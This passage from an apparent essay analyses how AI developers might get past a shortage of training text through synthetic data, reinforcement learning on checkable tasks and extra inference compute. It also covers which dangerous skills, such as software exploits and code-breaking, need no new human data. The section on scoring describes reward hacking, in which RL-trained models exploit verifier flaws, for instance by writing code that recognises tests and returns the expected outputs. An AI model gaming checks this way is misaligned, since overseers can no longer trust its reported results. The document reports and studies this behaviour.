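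The speed-up of 5 to 10 times probably overstates the gain for a leading developer. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a page in clean prose gives some of the same benefit as filtering. They also found synthetic text less helpful for larger models. Variety is another limit. Kazdan and colleagues found that texts with nearly the same meaning began to multiply in a synthetic collection at about a tenth of the size at which they did in web text.

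### How many years each method could add

The ideal amount of training text grows about 2.2-fold a year, so even a large increase in the stock of useful text would delay running out by only a limited time. Multiplying the stock by k adds ln k ÷ ln 2.2 years.

| Method | Equivalent increase in text | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the input | 1.3× | 4 months | Xu and colleagues |
| Four passes | 3.7× | 1.6 years | Muennighoff and colleagues |
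| Adding all images and video | up to 4.2× | up to 1.8 years | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Weight decay and averaging | 5.2× | 2 years | Kim and colleagues |
| One-third rephrased text | 5–10× | 2–3 years | Kang and colleagues |

The forecast for 2028 already includes repetition. The other four would add about seven years at most, if every gain held at full scale and none overlapped. Neither is likely, and sparse models could shorten the delay by a year and a half. But demand for text could grow more slowly than 2.2-fold a year, because developers now spend much of their training compute on reinforcement learning.

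### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Developers usually expect better algorithms to help with a shortage of text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) argues that better algorithms and better data are hard to separate. The usual estimates of algorithmic progress also count improvements in training data, and Millidge thinks these make up a large fraction of it. In his experience, few purely algorithmic changes in the previous three years or so had a massive effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers and mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and post-training, and both depend on good datasets. Epoch AI also calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer.

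*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a small-scale test of the idea, using open models and datasets from 2019 to 2025. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were filtering far larger scrapes of the web with programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model. In the test, better data contributed more than better model design, but the article calls it naive to conclude that data engineering produced most of AI's progress in those years. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments can't show whether it did, because they left out better data.

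If Millidge is right, the usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain from algorithms is too high once developers hit a data wall. Part of that gain came from picking the best pages from a huge supply, which gets harder once developers have found most of them. Gains from rewriting text and from better training methods could continue, since both get more out of the text developers already have.

### Experience that no text records

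All these methods draw on things that people have already written, filmed or photographed. Rewriting a thousand articles about an untested drug can't reveal whether it works. Most of what a nurse notices about a patient or a mechanic hears in an engine is never recorded. An AI system needs new observations to learn such things.

Some of this experience is easy to create, because a model can learn by trial and error wherever a computer can score its attempts. Scientific instruments also record a great deal of non-text data. According to a 2015 forecast cited by Villalobos and colleagues, genome sequencing alone would produce 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, though nobody knows how much a language model could learn from that data.

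The rest has to come from acting in the world, which Villalobos and colleagues think will probably become necessary if AI is to surpass human knowledge of the real world. A clinical trial can take years however many chips a developer owns, so abilities that depend on such evidence could remain stalled long after developers have worked around the shortage of text.

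## Reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check

A developer that has used up its text can still train a model by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI used the method to build o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. RL needs little human text but a great deal of compute, so it can help a developer overcome a shortage of text but helps much less with a shortage of chips.

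### One training step

Suppose a problem asks for the remainder of 7¹⁰⁰ ÷ 13, which is 9.

1. The model writes eight attempts. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with 9. Say two are right. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from every score. Each success now counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25.
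4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in the successful attempts become more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

If both successful attempts used the fact that 7¹² leaves a remainder of 1, the model becomes more likely to use that fact and similar ones next time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a training setup with 48 problems in each step and 16 attempts at each. They had about 53,000 maths problems and held back 1,000 for testing. One pass through the rest produces about 830,000 scored attempts without anyone having to write out a solution. The new information comes from the verifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones.

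Each score carries very little information, though. An attempt can run to more than 10,000 tokens but earns a single pass or fail, while in pretraining the model learns from every token. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI scaling, estimated in October 2025 that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each computing operation as pretraining does.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0, every difference from it is 0, and the parameters don't change. They also don't change if all eight succeed. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it learns nothing from 99.2% of groups of eight (0.999⁸). *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this is a drawback because the problems just out of reach are the ones that most require new ways of reasoning. Developers can start with easier problems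 and work up. They can also collect worked solutions to the unsolved problems and train on those until the model sometimes succeeds and RL can take over, as *CoScale-RL* (2026) proposes. This requires a person or a stronger model to write the solutions.

### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with RL compute. Their results fit an S-shaped curve:

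**share of the possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)**

C is the RL compute spent so far, C_mid is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the paper's best recipe, so a model gets 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid. In the paper's largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half.

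The curve's ceiling depends on the model, the set of problems and the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% of attempts correct to 61%. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised it. A larger model, using a sixth of the RL compute, overtook a smaller one. Developers who reach a ceiling therefore have ways to raise it, although a larger model also needs more pretraining.

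Ord is much more pessimistic. He read from a chart OpenAI published with o1 that 100 times as much RL compute had raised the model's score on a maths competition from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, whereas letting the finished model reason for longer achieves the same gain with 100 times as much inference compute. He estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation, which used to take 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take about a million times as much RL compute.

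The early gains took little extra compute only because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL adds about 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord concluded that developers would soon be unable to scale RL without greatly increasing total compute, and that there would be an appreciable slowdown from 2027.

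His argument about cost is hard to dispute. The millionfold figure is much shakier, because it multiplies several rough ratios and the original chart had no numbers on its compute axis. The estimate also assumes fixed training methods, and Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods.

Khatri and colleagues found an S-shaped curve, but work from 2026 often finds a straight line when compute or training steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that success on the training tasks rises by a steady amount each time the number of RL steps grows by a given factor. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues found the same pattern in two video games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026). Each tenfold increase in compute added 224 to 241 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to beat the version trained with a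 tenth of the compute nearly four times out of five. They doubt that every environment has such a scaling law, because in one of the games the best model size at first moved the wrong way as compute grew.

The difference matters because a straight line never reaches a ceiling. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both shapes to the same runs and found that they fit almost equally well. When they trained for nearly twice as long, results for a model trained on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while those for a model trained on maths and code bent towards a plateau. The early part of a run is therefore a poor guide to whether a ceiling is near.

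Even if performance keeps rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, that would help little if compute became limited, because each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor again. If spending froze, each tenfold increase in compute would take nearly seven years.

How well RL works also depends on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, where the researchers could repeat the whole process many times. They pretrained small language models on human games and then ran RL on puzzles. The models that had predicted human moves best before RL solved the most puzzles after it, and those pretrained on more games improved faster during RL. As total compute grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for their smallest model. A language model trained on maths text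 showed the same dependence on pretraining. A developer short of text would therefore start RL from a weaker position, though it could still gain by moving compute into RL.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

How much a data wall would hold RL back depends on whether RL teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

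Here is an invented test with two problems, before and after RL.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| pass@1 | 5.5% | 40% |
| pass@18 | 51% | 50% |
| pass@400 | 99% | 50% |

With one attempt, the RL model scores seven times as high as the base model. By 18 attempts, the base model has caught up because it occasionally solves problem B, which the RL model never does.

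*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossing in real models, on tests of maths, code and visual reasoning. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts at each problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the lead. When the researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest primary-school problems it had solved, they found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They concluded that RL brings out reasoning the model had already learned in pretraining. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

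The base model's score caught up with the RL-trained model's at between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test, and it caught up sooner when RL training had run longer. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov argued that if the score at that point is an upper bound on what RL can reach, pretraining limits RL, and running out of text would eventually stall both. He also cited a study in which 1,000 worked examples brought ordinary models close to RL-trained ones, which would be surprising if RL had taught the latter much.

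The crossing didn't always appear in later experiments. Cheng and colleagues often saw it in maths, but on a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Meta reports that pass@16 on its training tasks rose along with pass@1. Khatri and colleagues describe an earlier project, ProRL, in which a small model found solution strategies beyond those of its base model after 16,000 GPU-hours of RL.

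Solving more problems doesn't show that a model has learned new strategies, however. Cheng and colleagues proved that RL can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common. They also found that a model used fewer approaches to each problem after RL, but that 12.7% of its answers took an approach missing from the base model's 16 attempts at the same problem. Some of these approaches may not be new, since an approach that the base model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 44% of such samples (0.95¹⁶).

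In chess, Shen and colleagues could see the probability the model gave each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes made a wrong move more likely instead.

The evidence favours the view that RL mostly works on what pretraining supplies, but this limits RL less than it seems to. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the proof 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but in practice nobody could have got the whole proof out of it.

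### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

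Progress went well beyond one company's release. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved on 20 November with internal Claude models. Leech and colleagues report that counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, even though searching for them might suit a machine that can try many cases.

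So training on human text doesn't confine a model to results that humans already found. It's less clear how much RL contributed. The pass@k test would compare OpenAI's model with its base model on the same problems, but outsiders can't run it because the model is unreleased.

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, one agent given one prompt produced almost all the results. That suggests the model was reliable more than lucky. But Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took 1 million to 20 million tokens. Twenty million tokens is enough for 2,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, so the model may have tried many ideas that failed before it found one that worked.

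At least some of the proofs reuse known methods in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two unrelated problems. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. But he also remarks that human mathematicians are said to have only a few tricks each. If pretraining supplies the tricks and RL teaches a model to keep trying them and notice when they fail, both sides of the dispute are partly right.

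### The supply of tasks and the trouble with scores

Problems become less useful for training as the model improves, because it learns from a problem when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. If the model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves half the time, there is a 99% chance of getting such a mixture. If it solves the problem 99% of the time, the chance is only 8%. Khatri and colleagues therefore permanently dropped any problem once the model had solved it in 90% of attempts. To continue this kind of training, a developer needs a steady supply of harder problems with answers that can be checked.

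Mathematics has an unusually good supply of these tasks, because Lean can check a proof of any theorem that someone has stated precisely, and the supply is growing. In September an internal Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). Test suites can check code, and a computer can check whether an attempt to break into a test machine worked. In other fields people have to do much of the work of preparing training data. Meta enlisted more than 1,000 physicians to help with its data on health.

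A verifier can also reward the wrong thing. In the remainder problem, a model that guesses at random from 0 to 12 has a 47% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and training then strengthens the reasoning that came before the correct guess, even if it was nonsense. Yue and colleagues checked six of the hardest competition problems that an RL-trained model had solved, and found that only four had at least one answer with correct reasoning. A coding model can similarly pass by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. RL makes any trick that passes more common, so the model tends to learn to exploit the verifier's flaws.

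Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but Lean had a bug in 2026 that undermined its guarantee. Lean also checks only the statement it is given. The social media account theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. In training, a mismatch like this would reward the model for solving an easier problem than the one intended.

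### Long tasks and work without a verifier

Long tasks are difficult because the reward comes only at the end. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks but only about one in 29,000 200-step tasks. In almost every group of attempts at the longer tasks, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. Each attempt also takes longer and costs more. In Shen and colleagues' chess puzzles, a single wrong move meant no reward. After RL, the models considered more candidate moves but looked no further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of more than five moves.

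Scoring the intermediate steps would give the model more to learn from. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes the trade-off between a single score at the end, which takes little compute but is a weak signal, and a second model that judges each step, which takes extra compute. The judge can also be wrong, and RL will then train the model to exploit its mistakes.

When no program can score a kind of work, a developer has to hope that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to it. Cheng and colleagues tested this by training two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many tests outside maths and code, one improved where the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its code but did not help on every other kind of task. Meta saw steady gains on tasks left out of its model's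 training, though these can still closely resemble the training tasks. These experiments used far smaller models than today's best, which may transfer skills more widely. If they don't, a developer that relies on RL to get past a data wall will have to build tasks and verifiers for each kind of work separately.

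## Dangerous skills that need no more human data

Some dangerous skills have good automatic verifiers. A computer can check within moments whether an attack program has taken control of a test machine, or whether a proposed key decrypts a message. A data wall might therefore do little to slow progress in these skills, even in a model whose developer never set out to teach them.

How far this goes depends on the check that scores the model's attempts. The check has to use few resources, because a training run needs hundreds of thousands of scores, and it has to be fast, because the model can't take its next training step until the scores arrive. Whatever passes the check in training also has to work in reality.

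### Six skills, from easiest to hardest to check

The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Skill | What counts as success | Time for one check | How faithful the check is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptanalysis (breaking codes) | The proposed key or factors work | under a second | exact, for the problem as stated |
| Software exploits | A program takes control of a test machine | seconds to minutes | good for one flaw, weaker for a whole network |
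| AI research code | A model trains faster or scores higher | minutes to weeks | good at small scale, but some gains vanish in large runs |
| Computational biology | A simulator predicts that a molecule will behave as intended | seconds to hours | no better than the simulator |
| Laboratory biology | A physical experiment works | days to months | good, but results vary between attempts |
| Political manipulation | People change their opinions or votes | days to years | poor, because so much else influences people |

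AI research code is on the list because faster AI research would make all the other skills arrive sooner. Political manipulation comes last because there is no quick way to score an attempt to change an election, although a survey can measure a change of opinion.

Cryptanalysis has the cleanest check, but there is far more evidence about software exploits.

### Twice as many known flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner doesn't want, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 vulnerabilities newly numbered in public databases that year, over twice the total for 2025, and it believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*).

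Part of the rise comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*. But software companies' own counts have also risen sharply. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June and 1,415 in October, according to Hinton's (2026) *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier.

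Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports from VulnCheck's data that attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws and that this share has stayed steady. They exploit flaws found with AI at a similar rate. CyberScoop reports that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck attributed to AI in the first half of the year.

A steady share of a much larger total still means more exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions by 27 November to the American government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks, 45% more than in 2025. The share for 2026 could also rise, because attackers may not yet have exploited many of the flaws published since late August. Among flaws that attackers did exploit, the median delay after publication was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025.

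### Taking the hacking out of the training data

The most direct test of whether hacking skill depends on hacking data comes from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which deliberately weakened its Kimi K3.1 Pro model before releasing it in October. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including RL across hundreds of kinds of task.

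Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data and security tasks in the RL mix. It removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and measured the effect on an internal test that requires a model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts with the security data and 81% without it.

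Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The new training therefore added 57.5 points with the security data and 48 without, so more than four-fifths of the improvement remained after the data was removed. This comparison slightly understates the effect of removing the data, because a score near 100% has little room to rise. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%.

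The result only partly supports the argument. Moonshot didn't change K3's pretraining, so the model had already been trained on whatever the web contains about security. The experiment therefore can't show that a model could learn to hack with no human writing on the subject. Moonshot has also published little about its training data, and some of the gain may have come from new text about programming. Still, the experiment makes it likely that a developer can greatly improve a model's hacking skill through later training without new security text.

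It also suggests that the argument is slightly wrong about the mechanism. If removing the security tasks made so little difference, then verifiers for exploits can't have been the main source of the skill. Ordinary programming tasks probably were. A dangerous skill may not need its own verifier if a closely related harmless skill has one. This makes a data wall even less likely to limit hacking, because no developer is going to stop training on code.

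The figures come from Moonshot's own test, but the company presented the removal as a safety measure, so it had little reason to understate the drop.

Other developers are already making the data they lack. The *XekRung Technical Report* (2026), from a security laboratory at Alibaba, describes a model trained on large amounts of synthetic security data and then with RL. Training on the answers of stronger models may be harder. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at exploits because Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, which left Moonshot few answers to those requests to train on. If that is right, K3.1 Pro's improvement came mostly from Moonshot's own training.

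### A working exploit is not a whole attack

An exploit is one step in an attack. An intruder also has to move between machines, recover from mistakes and reach something worth stealing or breaking, and no simple test covers all of that. A case from May 2026 fits this objection. Google found the first known case of criminals using AI to build an exploit for a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but errors in how they implemented it probably hindered them (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

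Tests of longer attacks show the same weakness, though it is shrinking. The American and British governments' AI institutes had models attack a simulated corporate network in a sequence of 32 steps. According to NIST, the American standards agency, the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, those averages would imply success rates of about 99.3% and 95.8% per step. Real steps differ in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show how a small difference in reliability at each step can greatly change how far a model gets in a long task.

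The gap was wider on harder exploits. Kimi K3 succeeded at none of 41 tasks involving the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, while the strongest models averaged 20, TechInformed reports. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would get less help from those models.

Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, describes a test built around long scenarios in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it at the end of 2025. The leading closed models solved their first scenarios early in 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. Irregular thinks the remaining gap has less to do with security knowledge than with staying coherent over a long operation and adapting to setbacks. The objection described 2025 well, but it has become weaker since.

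A company's network won't give an intruder clear scores showing which attempts nearly worked, and a failed attempt may alert its defenders. But a model needs scores mainly while it is learning, and a developer can provide them on test machines running the same software that thousands of organisations use. This training should help least on unfamiliar networks.

Some judgements, such as whether a software flaw matters, lack a clean score even in a test. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical in severity, while the software's maintainers gave that rating to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer program, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months,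 Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

### Defenders run the same checks

Anything that helps an attacker find a flaw also helps the software's owner find it first. Mozilla's engineers connected Anthropic's models to their existing automatic testing system and fixed 271 bugs in a single Firefox release, Help Net Security reports. So far, defenders seem to have kept pace with attackers. The Next Web, citing VulnCheck's mid-year figures, reports that roughly 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. Hinton writes that researchers at Cisco Talos, a security group, expect the surge in new flaws to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

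Fixing software flaws is much slower than finding them. In April Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model so they can search important software for flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that seven months later only 217 flaws had been marked as fixed, out of 37,966 findings by VulnCheck's count. Between September and November Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

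The comparison by VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, is too harsh. Cornelißen checked Anthropic's figures and found that the company had passed only 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629 of them, a rate of 12%, which is still low. Anthropic blames the human review each finding needs before anyone reports it, and has confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report.

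Verifiers have made flaws easier to find, but people still have to decide whether a flaw matters, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project reported 120 flaws in 15 programs, each with a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Careful checking gets flaws fixed but limits how many a team can report. Microsoft and Oracle can pay for that work, but many of the volunteers who maintain free software can't, and a single unrepaired flaw is enough for an attacker.

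### Codes and factoring records

The security of RSA, a common encryption method, depends on large numbers being hard to factor, though a proposed answer is easy to check. It takes some effort to find that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but one multiplication confirms it. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

The public record for factoring an official RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. It was broken twice in September 2026, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing free software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines.

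This was good engineering more than new mathematics. By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of AI chips. The usual RSA key today has 2,048 bits and is about a billion times harder to factor than a 1,024-bit key by the same formula, so faster software alone won't break it.

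A better method might break encryption, and finding one is a mathematical problem. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, reports that the companies found weaknesses and told the American government about them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Still, of the skills in the table, cryptanalysis most resembles the mathematics AI mastered in 2026 and seems the least likely to be held back by a shortage of human text.

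Full-sized keys would make poor training problems, because every attempt would fail and a near miss would earn no credit. Developers can instead use smaller numbers or score how fast a program runs.

### Code that improves AI

Programs that train AI models are also easy to score, by how quickly the model learns or how well it performs after training. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising this kind of code, from the broad ones that most economically valuable work requires. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones don't. A data wall could produce this split, with AI improving quickly at making training efficient but only slowly at everything else.

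They also say a lack of good data could stop the acceleration. As a counterargument, they cite earlier work by Ho and colleagues, who argued that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as adding data. If so, AI that improved algorithms would partly make up for the shortage of text.

### Why biology is slower

Biology worries governments at least as much as hacking. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The best direct evidence about novices is more reassuring. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks (Hong and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

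The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, and today's models are far more capable than the ones it tested. It also measured how well a model can help a beginner, not what the model itself can learn. But the result fits the idea that laboratory work depends on practical skill that a model has little chance to acquire by trial and error.

Molecular design is further along, because more of it happens on a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed in November that the company's general-purpose models can design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. UA.News reports that about 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests. At that rate, a researcher who tests 20 designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89²⁰). But binding doesn't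 show that a protein does anything useful or harmful inside a living body.

A success rate of 11% would be plenty for RL, but the time it takes to score each attempt is a problem. Suppose a training run has 1,000 steps of 768 attempts each, as in Khatri and colleagues' setup. If a computer can check all the attempts in a step at once, within a minute, the run spends about 17 hours waiting for scores. If each attempt needs a two-week experiment, the run spends about 38 years waiting, even in a laboratory big enough to do 768 experiments at a time. A bigger laboratory wouldn't help much, because the steps must run one after another. The run would also need 768,000 experiments, or about $77 million worth at $100 each.

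A simulator could avoid the wait by predicting the result of an experiment in seconds. But most biological simulators learn from past experiments, so they are least reliable on molecules unlike any already tested, which are the ones a designer of new molecules wants. RL makes this worse because it rewards designs that the simulator scores too highly. Developers can test the most promising designs in a laboratory and use the results to correct the simulator. This reduces the number of experiments they need, but they still face a data wall in the form of a shortage of measurements.

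Automated laboratories could shorten the delay, because robots can work through the night, repeat a procedure exactly and pass the results straight back to a model. If they cut a two-week test to a day, the example run would wait less than three years instead of 38. Some biological skills would then move much closer to the top of the table, especially those where the chemistry is quick and handling takes up most of the time. Tests on cells or animals would speed up less, because robots can't make either grow faster.

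## Spending more compute when the model is used

After training, a developer can still get better answers from a model by using more inference compute on each one. This needs no new text or larger training run, but the developer has to use the extra compute again for every question, and the chips come from the same limited supply as those used for training.

### Forms of extra inference

The most common way to use more compute is to have the model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Each step becomes part of the text it works from, so it can build on earlier results or correct mistakes. Most leading models let the user choose how much reasoning to pay for.

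Another approach is to make many separate attempts at a problem and pick the best. Search saves some of that compute by scoring partial solutions and continuing only the promising ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, groups these methods under the name test-time scaling. Developers can also run copies of a model as a team of agents that divide up a job, work at the same time and check each other's results. Ten agents cost about ten times as much per hour as one, but they may finish sooner.

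*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, looked ahead by running its neural network thousands of times before each move. This search raised the same network's Elo rating from 3,055, about the level of a human professional, to 5,185, far above the best human players.

### Many attempts need a way to spot the right one

By the pass@k formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, repeated attempts raise the chance of at least one success as follows:

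| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce some right answers, but this only helps if someone or something can pick them out. Suppose a second model judges the answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Of the 1,000 answers, about 10 are right and 990 are wrong. The judge accepts about 9 of the right answers and 50 of the wrong ones, so an answer picked at random from those it accepts has about a 15% chance of being right. Making 10,000 attempts doesn't change that chance, because the proportions stay the same.

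The same judge does much better on easier problems. If half the attempts are right, about 95% of the answers it accepts are right. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra compute helps more at inference than in training if the judge is good and the task is easy enough. A reliable proof checker removes the limit, because it accepts no wrong proofs.

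Taking the most common answer from many attempts doesn't require a judge, but it works only if the model gives the right answer most often. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, more attempts make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

Repeated attempts are also a useful baseline for judging longer reasoning. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows scores rising in a straight line when inference compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, also by Ord, points out that repeated attempts can produce a similar line. Ord guesses that o1 did better than repeated attempts would, but says the published data provide little evidence either way.

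### The exchange rate with training compute

A developer that can't train a larger model needs to know how much extra inference would make up for it. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI that a developer could cut training compute by about 90% and keep the same performance by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique for making this trade saves about a factor of ten. Epoch AI adds that the trade works over a few orders of magnitude at most, and that returns diminish beyond that in either direction.

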